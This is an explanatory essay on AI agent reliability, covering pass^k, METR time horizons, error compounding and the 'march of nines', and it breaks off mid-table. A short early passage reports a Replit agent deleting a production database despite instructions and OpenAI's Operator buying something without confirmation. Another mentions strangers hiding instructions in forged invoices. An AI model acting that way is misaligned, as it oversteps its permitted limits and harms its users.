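# Do AI agents need a sudden jump in reliability before they can work in unconstrained environments?

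## What the question means and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. At each step it might read a file, run a command, open a web page or send a message, and it uses the result to choose its next action. By late 2026 agents can finish long, well-specified tasks without help, especially in programming. People who agree about what the models can do still disagree about whether anyone should leave them to work unsupervised in open settings.

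The same agent can face two different jobs. In one, a developer gives it a copy of a code repository, a description of a bug and the means to run code. The agent edits the files, and automatic tests check the repair. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a standard benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Verified, in which a repair counts only if the failing tests now pass and no other test breaks. If the agent makes a mess, the developer throws the copy away. In the other job, the agent runs a small company's inbox and pays its bills. No test checks whether an email is right, and nobody reviews each action before the agent takes it. Suppliers change their bank details, customers make requests nobody foresaw, some of the people writing in are trying to steal, and a payment to the wrong account may never be recovered.

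Agents with access to live systems have already done damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In both cases, the developers had rated the agent as capable in their own assessments.

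The wording of the question seems to come from Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an investor's post written in the weeks when AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, was new. The post argued that people can do a nearly infinite number of things on the internet, that agents would have to write their own code to handle new cases, and that "we need a step function improvement in models" before they could. It described building a working agent in an "unconstrained environment" as an open research problem. The models of that time are long obsolete, but the claim has persisted, partly because neither "step function" nor "unconstrained" has one settled meaning.

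### Agent, capability, reliability

A model can act only through the software around it, called the scaffold, which connects it to tools, stores its notes, repeats failed calls and runs checks. According to Anthropic's guide, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together, so either may be the cause of a poor score. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which surveys existing definitions, grades agents by how complex a goal they can handle and how many kinds of work they can move between. The inbox involves more complex goals and more kinds of work than the repository does.

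Capability means what an agent can do at least some of the time, and benchmarks usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability means how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent does what it is capable of. Rabanser and colleagues drew these four qualities from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making. An agent that pays invoices is consistent if it treats the same invoice the same way each time. It is robust if it copes when a supplier phrases a request oddly or the bank's software times out. It is predictable if its stated confidence tracks its chance of being right, so that it can refer doubtful payments to a person. It is safe if its mistakes stay small.

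Two agents with the same capability score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose both succeed at 90% of their tasks, but one always fails on invoices in foreign currencies while the other fails on a random tenth. The owner can keep foreign invoices away from the first agent but can't avoid the second agent's failures this way. Rabanser and colleagues therefore define reliability independently of capability. Whether the two rise together in practice is an empirical question. Their definition covers ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so an agent with a good reliability score could still be fooled by the thieves writing to the inbox.

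### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k measures whether an agent can do a task, as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k measures how reliably it does the task, as the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A programmer who can test all five attempts and keep one that works will almost always get a working solution, but a company that needs five correct payments out of five has only a 33% chance of getting them.

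Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for a simulated customer-service desk. They run each task n times, count the c runs that succeed, and estimate

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of c. The averaging over tasks matters more than it may seem to. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been a 61% gamble, eight successes in eight attempts would have come up about 2% of the time. Yao and colleagues measured roughly 25%, because the model solved some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever.

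A later model shows a similar split. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A benchmark average of 80% is compatible with a pass^5 anywhere from 33%, if the agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, to 80%, if it always solves four tasks in five and never solves the other. An owner would much prefer the second agent, provided somebody can tell in advance which tasks it will fail. Retries help only with tasks the agent solves some of the time.

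Single runs also mislead because scores vary randomly from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They found that a score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, so an apparent jump of three points between two models may be noise.

Arguments about unsupervised work use two more measures. "Nines" describe the success rate, so two nines means 99% and three nines means 99.9%, and each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. The per-step error rate is the chance that a single action in a long task is wrong and is never corrected. Corrected errors don't count because an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can make quite a few and still succeed.

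### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress in agents is METR's time horizon, which expresses what an agent can do in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the procedure. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals to do them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Agents then attempt each task several times. For each agent the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

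p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the probability is 80%.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, an agent whose 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon about two hundred times shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of two hours and a 99% horizon of about three minutes. The 99% figures are extrapolated from a formula, well outside the range where anyone has checked its fit. METR expects 99% horizons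 to follow a similar trend but does not publish them, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR says that its time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A ten-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can run alone for ten hours. Horizons also don't add up across jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A month of managing an inbox is largely a long series of short jobs like that, so pass^k over many small tasks may matter there at least as much as the horizon does. The people used for comparison are also new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real issues from one of METR's own repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained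 it.

The task timings are fairly uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that for 29% of METR's 228 tasks, the length is an expert's estimate because there were no usable timings. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that jumps of the same size on METR's chart can differ in difficulty. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

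### Degrees of constraint

An environment is unconstrained in the full sense when nobody has fixed the tasks, inputs, other actors or possible actions in advance, and no person approves each action. Sequoia Capital's post called an agent constrained if it had a predefined set of commands and unconstrained if it could act freely on the internet, which is too coarse a distinction. Most real settings lie somewhere between a fully unconstrained environment and a sealed test, and they differ in at least five respects.

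Tasks differ in how fully they are specified. A bug report with tests is almost fully specified, while "deal with the suppliers" is barely specified at all. Fully specified tasks are often verifiable, meaning that a program can quickly check whether the agent succeeded, and agents are strongest on verifiable tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the models proved weaker at judgment than at coding.

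Environments also differ in how much they change, who else is present, and whether those others are hostile. In METR's original tasks, almost nothing changed unless the agent changed it, whereas prices, web pages and colleagues' files all change while an agent is working. Two of the main efforts to measure agents also leave out attacks, such as attempted fraud. METR's original tasks involved no other agents of any kind, and Rabanser and colleagues set attacks aside.

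Environments also differ in whether the agent can undo its actions. It may be unable to recover a payment to a thief, for example. Kwa and colleagues call their own tasks "unpunishing" because a single mistake causes failure in very few of them, unlike in chess, where one blunder can lose the game. They chose such tasks partly because harsher ones would have made the human timings more expensive.

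Finally, agents differ in whether a person checks their work. In *New Paper*, a blog post on their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish augmentation from automation. A tool that augments a person can be less reliable than an agent that decides by itself, because someone reviews what the tool produces. They call this a reliability "discount".

An engineer can loosen some of these constraints and keep the others tight. The inbox agent might read and draft anything but pay only known suppliers, up to a limit. How much the degree of constraint matters depends on what one measures. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features of real work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but their success improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. But Princeton's *Key Findings*, a results page from Rabanser's group, reports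 that reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and barely at all on open-ended tasks.

### Three readings of "a step-function improvement"

In mathematics, a step function stays flat, jumps, and then stays flat again. A step-function improvement is a sudden large gain, rather than the same gain made in many small increments. People who say that agents need one may be making any of three claims, and each requires different evidence.

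People who say agents need a sudden jump may mean that the gap is large. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan hold that high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) before unreliability stops being an issue. Going from 90% to 99.9% cuts failures a hundredfold, but that large improvement need not be sudden. If the failure rate halved every year, agents would get there in a little under seven years, without a jump in any one year or a change of method. The three expect each extra nine to be about as hard as the one before, which suggests long, gradual progress. They also doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach the reliability this work needs.

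Or they may mean that progress must be discontinuous, because the missing ability comes all at once or not at all. This could be true even if the gap is small. An agent might handle 98% of a company's mail well and fail on the rest for a single reason, such as obeying instructions that strangers hide in forged invoices. If the next model, after the usual training, learned to distinguish its employer's orders from a stranger's, it would stop failing on the last 2% all at once. An abrupt change in *use* is different, because it can happen while reliability improves gradually. For example, a company that stops reviewing payments once errors fall below one in a thousand will seem to switch to autonomous agents overnight.

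The remaining possibility is that agents need a new method, because reliability would level off too low with more of the current kind of training. A new method would not have to cause a sudden jump. It could start out no better than the old one and improve on it gradually over several years, and it might only need to add the last nine of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) will improve agents across the board, or whether each weakness will need painstaking work of its own.

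Sequoia Capital's post combined the claims. It described agents as far from working in the open, called for a step function in models, and then listed piecemeal repairs, including a better browser and better guardrails. It also complained that agents got stuck after unexpected errors. That weakness has since shrunk. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause, and repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 2 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. The samples are small, and o1's failures came on harder tasks. Even so, a real obstacle mostly went away between two models, though the counts don't show whether it went gradually, in a jump, or because OpenAI had changed how it trained them.

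### The three views and where they part

On one view agents need a jump, in at least one of these senses, before anyone can sensibly leave them alone in open settings. On another, steady progress is enough: people hand over more work as the failure rate falls, and no single leap decides the matter. Pathak, in *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, puts the case for system design, arguing that trouble in production stems largely from the engineering around the model, such as weak isolation and error handling, and less from the limits of the model itself. Someone could hold parts of all three. They part on five points:

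- How reliable an unsupervised agent has to be. The more nines a job requires, the larger the gap, and the answer for sorting mail may be nothing like the answer for moving money.
- Whether reliability rises along with capability. If it does, better models will bring it with them. If it lags, somebody has to work on it directly.
- How well success on verifiable tasks carries over to realistic, loosely specified work.
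- How agents fail when they act in live settings. Spending limits and permissions contain some failures, but they do little about bad judgment within what the agent is allowed to do.
- Whether progress so far has come in jumps, or only looks that way on certain scales.

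## The case that agents need a jump in reliability

Hardly anyone says outright that agents need a sudden jump. The clearest statement of that view is still the Sequoia Capital post in which Dan Chen compared agents on the open internet to toddlers who have swapped toy cars for real ones. But Chen allowed that experiments with prompts, plugins and agent design could plausibly begin to close the gap.

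Several people whose arguments support the case for a jump don't call for one themselves. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, expects years of steady work. Rabanser and colleagues think reliability will hold back deployment unless developers work on it directly, but they don't say it has to jump. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and persistent critic of language models, wants a different kind of system, which could still improve gradually. The full case for a jump has to draw on all of them. It is roughly that errors multiply over long tasks, so high-stakes work demands several more nines of reliability, and that current training leaves out abilities an unsupervised agent needs.

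### How small errors multiply

Suppose the inbox agent needs 100 actions to settle a month's bills, and any mistake it fails to correct ruins the job. Call the per-step error rate e. The agent gets its first action right with probability 1 − e. It gets the first two right with probability (1 − e)², as long as the odds on the second action don't depend on what happened in the first. Over n actions,

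P(success) = (1 − e)^n

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An agent that gets 99% of its actions right will therefore fail most 100-step jobs. To finish a 1,000-step job 99% of the time, it needs e = 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.00001, which means 99.999% success on each step. When errors are rare, dividing the acceptable failure rate for the whole job by the number of steps gives approximately the error rate allowed per step. If the bills take 100 steps and must come out right 99.9% of the time, the agent can make only one uncorrected mistake per 100,000 actions. Raising the requirement to 99.999% lowers that limit to one in ten million.

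In 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue against language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces LeCun's posts. In them, e is the chance that a token leads outside the tree of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun argued that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that are not autoregressive.

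LeCun has kept to this position. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same formula on slides from September 2025, with the comment that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces the argument to a paper LeCun published in 2022.

### Which premises hold

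The algebra is correct, but as Miranda points out, it describes a real system only if the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the system never recovers from an error. LeCun conceded part of this in 2024, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

Error rates vary from job to job. Suppose an agent never fails on half its jobs and has a 2% chance of failing at each step of the other half, so that its average error rate is 1%. Over 100 steps it completes 57% of its jobs, compared with 37% for an agent with a uniform 1% error rate. Over 1,000 steps it still completes half of them, while the other agent completes almost none.

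Error rates also vary within a single answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, because grammar and context more or less settle the rest. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer becomes

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and all other tokens. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens, 50 of them key, with a 1% error rate on the key tokens and one in 100,000 on the others. It comes out right about 60% of the time. This rescues long outputs less than it might seem to, because errors still multiply across the key decisions. If an answer ten times as long contains ten times as many key tokens, the chance of success drops below 1%. The useful lesson for agents is that n should count decisions that matter, such as which account to pay, and that the decline depends on how fast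 those pile up as jobs get longer.

Agents can do worse if their mistakes aren't independent. Researchers found this problem in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. The system has practised only in situations the expert got into, so one mistake can put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies bounds from this research to text generation. With an error rate of ε per step over T steps, the expected total error is εT if mistakes don't make later ones more likely, and it can grow as fast as εT² if they do. At an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, that is 0.1 mistakes in the first case and up to 10 in the second.

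Some evidence from agents also supports this case. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* describes LOCA-Bench, a test in which agents work through increasing amounts of material. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer when the test came out in February 2026, fell from 96% success with 8,000 tokens of material to 14.7% with 256,000. More material is also harder to search, so accumulated mistakes don't explain all of the decline. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports a study by Froger and colleagues, who found agents less reliable in sessions that nobody resets between tasks. Managing an inbox is one example of such a session. But Froger and colleagues also improved reliability by training agents on sequences of tasks, which is a change to the familiar technique of reinforcement learning.

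The weakest premise is that errors are permanent. Miranda proposes an experiment comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back, but reports no result. In the two-state model, an agent that goes off track on 1% of its steps and has a 10% chance of recovering at each step after that will be on track about 91% of the time, however long the job. LeCun's formula gives 37% after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000. Models that write out pages of reasoning before answering do better on maths and coding than models that answer at once, which would not happen if every extra token only added risk. According to Arachne Mag, benchmark scores in those fields rise roughly with the logarithm of the computing power a model uses while answering. *Beyond Exponential Decay* also notes that models routinely correct themselves partway through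 an answer.

The formula still applies in live settings even when an agent can recover from errors, because some mistakes can't be undone. If the agent errs on 1% of steps and repairs 19 of every 20 errors, its uncorrected error rate is 0.05% per step, and it completes a 1,000-step job 61% of the time. The argument therefore holds if e counts only errors that are irreversible or go unnoticed. Checks and repeated attempts, which belong to the case for system design, can reduce e further.

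In any case, LeCun's conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone. Even if training can never bring e to zero, an error rate of one in 100,000 is low enough for a 1,000-step job, and nothing in the formula prevents training from getting there. Each time e halves, the agent can take on jobs twice as long at the same success rate, so steady progress on e lets it do steadily longer jobs. On long tasks, this progress does look like a jump. As e falls from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01%, success over 1,000 steps rises from nearly zero to 37% and then to 90%.

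LeCun now makes an exception for coding and maths. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he accepted that language models work well in these fields, on the grounds that reasoning in them is largely the manipulation of symbols. But programs and proofs are long, and a single wrong token can ruin them. If errors compounded according to the formula (1 − e)^n, models should do worst in these fields.

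*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) offers a possible way around the problem of accumulating errors. In its theory, the accumulation depends on how strongly distant parts of an output depend on one another. The accumulated error has an upper bound where dependencies are mostly local, as Majumdar takes them to be in code, and a lower bound where everything depends on everything else, as in free-form writing. Code seems a doubtful example, since a line in a large program can depend on a definition thousands of lines away. Automated tests run as the agent writes code may limit errors more than local dependencies do, and Majumdar shows that intermittent checks reduce the accumulated error.

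### Openness and the long tail

Errors compound over long tasks, even in a sealed environment. An open environment also adds variety, which is the subject of a separate argument from LeCun. He told Fridman that developers can train a model on the sort of questions that make up perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too numerous for any training to cover. As evidence, he mentioned models that answered a question well but produced nonsense when someone replaced a few words of the question with words from another language.

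That example concerns the models of 2024 and earlier. The long tail remains, because a company's inbox will always produce messages that resemble nothing in the training data, but an agent won't necessarily mishandle them. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that text can be unlike the training data and still be coherent and true. LeCun's argument holds only to the extent that models look up answers to familiar cases rather than learning rules that carry over to new ones. That may well differ between types of work, so a long tail doesn't by itself put a ceiling on reliability, though it is a reason to expect the last few per cent to take a long time.

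### The march of nines

In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel about riding around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. The car drove perfectly and Karpathy thought the technology was very close, but it took many more years. Karpathy calls this a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". Karpathy roughly recalls that the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

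The march of nines applies where failure does serious harm. Karpathy includes production software, where a mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, but not casual programming, where little is at stake. Asked when agents would be able to do an employee's work, he guessed about a decade and called the problems "tractable". If agents gained nines at Tesla's pace, going from 90% to 99.999% reliability would take seven to ten years, which happens to match his guess. But Karpathy presents the decade as an intuition, and agents have improved a good deal since that interview.

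Patel objected that self-driving teams had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. If so, moving agents into a new line of work should be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy partly agreed but said the models still had many gaps and didn't generalise as well as Patel suggested.

Rabanser and colleagues also expect every nine to be equally hard, so they reject a straight-line projection of their own reliability scores, which would have agents reaching 100% within three years. Neither they nor Karpathy have measured the effort behind each nine in language-model agents, and the assumption could be wrong in either direction. Later nines may take more effort because developers have to find failures before they can fix them, and seeing ten failures takes about 1,000 runs at 99% reliability but about a million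 at 99.999%. They may also take less effort if many of the remaining failures share one cause.

Rabanser and colleagues give their figure of three to five nines for high-stakes work in reply to the suggestion that people will tolerate unpredictable failures once agents are accurate enough. The figure is a judgment rather than the result of a calculation, and its range is wide. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a month would fail about once a month at three nines and about once in eight years at five. The figure also applies to agents whose failures come without warning, so an agent that reliably passed its doubtful cases to a person could be useful with fewer nines.

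If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, that counts against a sudden jump. For an agent that starts at 90% reliability and gains one nine per unit of work, the failure rate after w units is 0.1 × 10^(−w), which falls smoothly. On an ordinary chart of success rates, progress would even seem to slow, with gains of 9 percentage points for the first unit of work, 0.9 for the second and 0.09 for the third. The argument from nines supports a jump only if one also assumes that the current method will stop adding nines before agents are reliable enough for unconstrained environments.

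### The abilities that may need a new method

Yann LeCun argues that agents can't be reliable unless they can predict what their actions will do. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that almost none of today's agents can. His proposed remedy is a world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. An agent with such a model could simulate sequences of actions and choose one that reached the goal. LeCun told Gamble that this is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". For example, before paying an invoice with new bank details, the agent would predict that the money might go to a thief and be impossible to recover.

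LeCun's design learns an abstract summary of a situation and makes predictions at that level, ignoring details that nobody could predict. For example, a pen balanced on a hand will fall when someone lets go of it, but nobody can predict the exact direction. LeCun has a commercial interest in this approach because he founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

The diagnosis is more persuasive for robots and factories, which are among AMI Labs' stated markets, than for office work. LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. That can't be true for software, because repairing a program requires some idea of what an edit will do, and LeCun makes an exception for coding. Managing an inbox falls between physical work and coding. Everything in an inbox is text, but the consequences of an agent's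 actions depend on how suppliers, customers and thieves behave. If models can learn to anticipate people's reactions from text and practice, agents for this kind of work don't need LeCun's redesign.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that what agents lack is instead the ability to learn on the job. Developers normally fix a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They reason that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need updating, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton thinks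 a training algorithm he and Javed have worked on can solve it.

Arachne Mag makes a more practical version of the complaint. A clever person can pick up a new task in hours or days, while teaching it to a model may take months and millions of dollars, by which time the business may have changed. Agents have a partial substitute for this kind of learning, because their scaffolds can store notes. Karpathy compares what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text in its context window to working memory. An agent that reads its notes on a supplier each morning has in a sense learned about that supplier. So the disagreement is about whether notes can substitute for experience. They seem adequate for facts, such as a supplier's payment terms, but less obviously so for skills, such as recognizing odd requests. The LOCA-Bench results also suggest that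 simply adding more text has drawbacks.

An unsupervised agent also has to know when it is wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found current agents weakest at this. They recommend that developers work on this ability directly, perhaps through targeted training or better scaffolds, but they don't conclude that it needs a new method.

The remaining candidate is judgment in work where nobody can quickly check the result. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, but Arachne Mag cites research in which the benefits of this training fell away outside fields like maths and coding. Developers are now building practice environments for tasks such as financial modelling. The essay argues that these are unlikely to cover most office work, because many tasks have no agreed measure of success and users want different things from the same task. It concludes, with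 little confidence, that agents will probably remain unreliable, but it doesn't claim that they need a sudden jump. Of the arguments for a new method, this one is the most relevant to unconstrained environments, because it explains why agents could keep improving on benchmarks and still disappoint in open settings. It would be much weaker if practice on verifiable tasks turned out to improve judgment elsewhere.

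### What would make a jump necessary

These arguments show that agents need a new method only if the rate of uncorrected errors stops falling while it is still too high for the job. If the current method couldn't get below one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, an agent would complete a 1,000-step job about 90% of the time at best, no matter how much data and computing power its developers added. LeCun argues only that the error rate can't reach zero, which is a much weaker claim. Evidence of a higher limit would be a series of models that all failed at about the same rate on the same tasks, even though each was trained with more resources than the last.

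Majumdar offers some evidence of floors, though for types of writing rather than for agents. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models' scores have bunched together well short of full marks, whereas on the maths benchmarks where scores have bunched, the top ones are nearly perfect. Bunching is ambiguous evidence, because different companies' models may score alike because their training is similar, not because they have reached a limit.

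The floor would also have to come from the method and not from the task. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the input resolves. The ratio is a share of uncertainty, so an R* of 0.9 doesn't mean 90% success. Some of the shortfall comes from information that exists but that the agent lacks, such as a promise the owner made to a supplier by phone. The rest comes from matters of taste that have no fixed answer. Majumdar proves that no model of any design can exceed the ceiling with the input it has. A world model that had never heard of the phone call would be just as stuck as a language model, and either could get unstuck by asking the owner. Failures of this kind call for better access to information, and no leap in the model's abilities would cure them.

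If the current method's error rate has a real floor, agents would need a new method. They would need a sudden jump only if early or partial versions of that new method also helped little. That could happen where a single missing ability causes most of the failures, but the people working on replacements don't describe their progress that way. LeCun told Gamble that the first ten of more than fifteen years on world models were essentially a failure. At Brown, he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

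## The case that steady improvement is enough

LeCun's formula also supports the opposite conclusion, because a slightly higher success rate per step lets an agent finish a much longer task. On this view, developers keep cutting error rates by ordinary means, companies hand over longer and riskier jobs as the rates fall, and agents become fit to work alone gradually rather than through any single model or method.

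For steady improvement to be enough, error rates have to keep falling at the high success rates that unsupervised work requires, not just at the 50% level that METR's best-known chart reports. There is good evidence that agents are finishing longer tasks over time, but much less evidence about what happens at success rates of 99% and above.

### Small gains and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made the same simplifying assumptions as LeCun (a constant error rate, independent errors and no self-correction) but solved for the length of the task. An agent with a step accuracy of p can complete tasks of

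H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps at a success rate of s. With 99% accuracy per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. With 99.9% it has an even chance of finishing 693, and with 99.99%, 6,931. On a benchmark of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point and looks like stagnation, but the agent can now do tasks ten times as long.

The same formula gives the step accuracy an agent needs for its horizon to keep doubling. If the agent starts with a 50% chance of completing a single step, doubling its horizon five times, from one step to 32, requires step accuracy to rise to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, and the fifth requires a gain of 2.

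These gains are small in percentage points but large relative to the error rate. Once errors are rare, developers must halve the error rate each time they want to double the horizon, and the formula doesn't show that the tenth halving will be as easy as the first. It does show that agents can take on much longer tasks without a sudden jump in accuracy. Whether developers can keep halving the error rate is an empirical question.

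### How fast the horizon has grown

METR has tracked agents' progress on this the longest. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the time horizon, METR observed that agents often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to complete many steps in sequence. They couldn't yet reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant, which is similar to managing an inbox.

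In METR's first data, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity at a finite date. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170 and about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more.

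| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow more than threefold a year if they double every 196 days, and almost sevenfold if they double every 131 days. The 2019 figures match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

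Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the revised set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the trend steeper. The new doubling time since 2023 is still within the original estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time stable in every reanalysis, but notes that the people who timed the harder tasks may have been more skilled, an untested bias that could change the doubling time.

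Another doubt is that Nguyen and Fithian found 2-minute and 30-minute tasks to be almost equally hard for AI. Leading models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in their horizons may have required little improvement in ability. But horizons kept growing quickly after that. On the revised tasks, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has a 50% horizon of about two hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has one of about 12 hours. That is a doubling roughly every four months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged that progress that year was somewhat faster than before but included no very large jumps.

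The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% figure. The interval is wide because METR has few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 could do most of them. METR had timed people successfully completing only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so it had to estimate the length of the rest. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

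Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues found in their November update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though judgment lagged.

### From a 50% horizon to several nines

No sensible owner would let an agent pay bills unsupervised at a 50% success rate, so the case for steady improvement needs a way to get from 50% horizons to much higher success rates. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one, modelled on radioactive decay. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, which is the agent's half-life. The half-life is the same as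 the 50% horizon. For a task of length t and a half-life of h,

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

and the longest task the agent can do at a success rate of q is

H_q = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

Apart from using minutes instead of steps, this is the same mathematics as in Sinha and colleagues' formula. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it gives these results:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
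|---|---|---|
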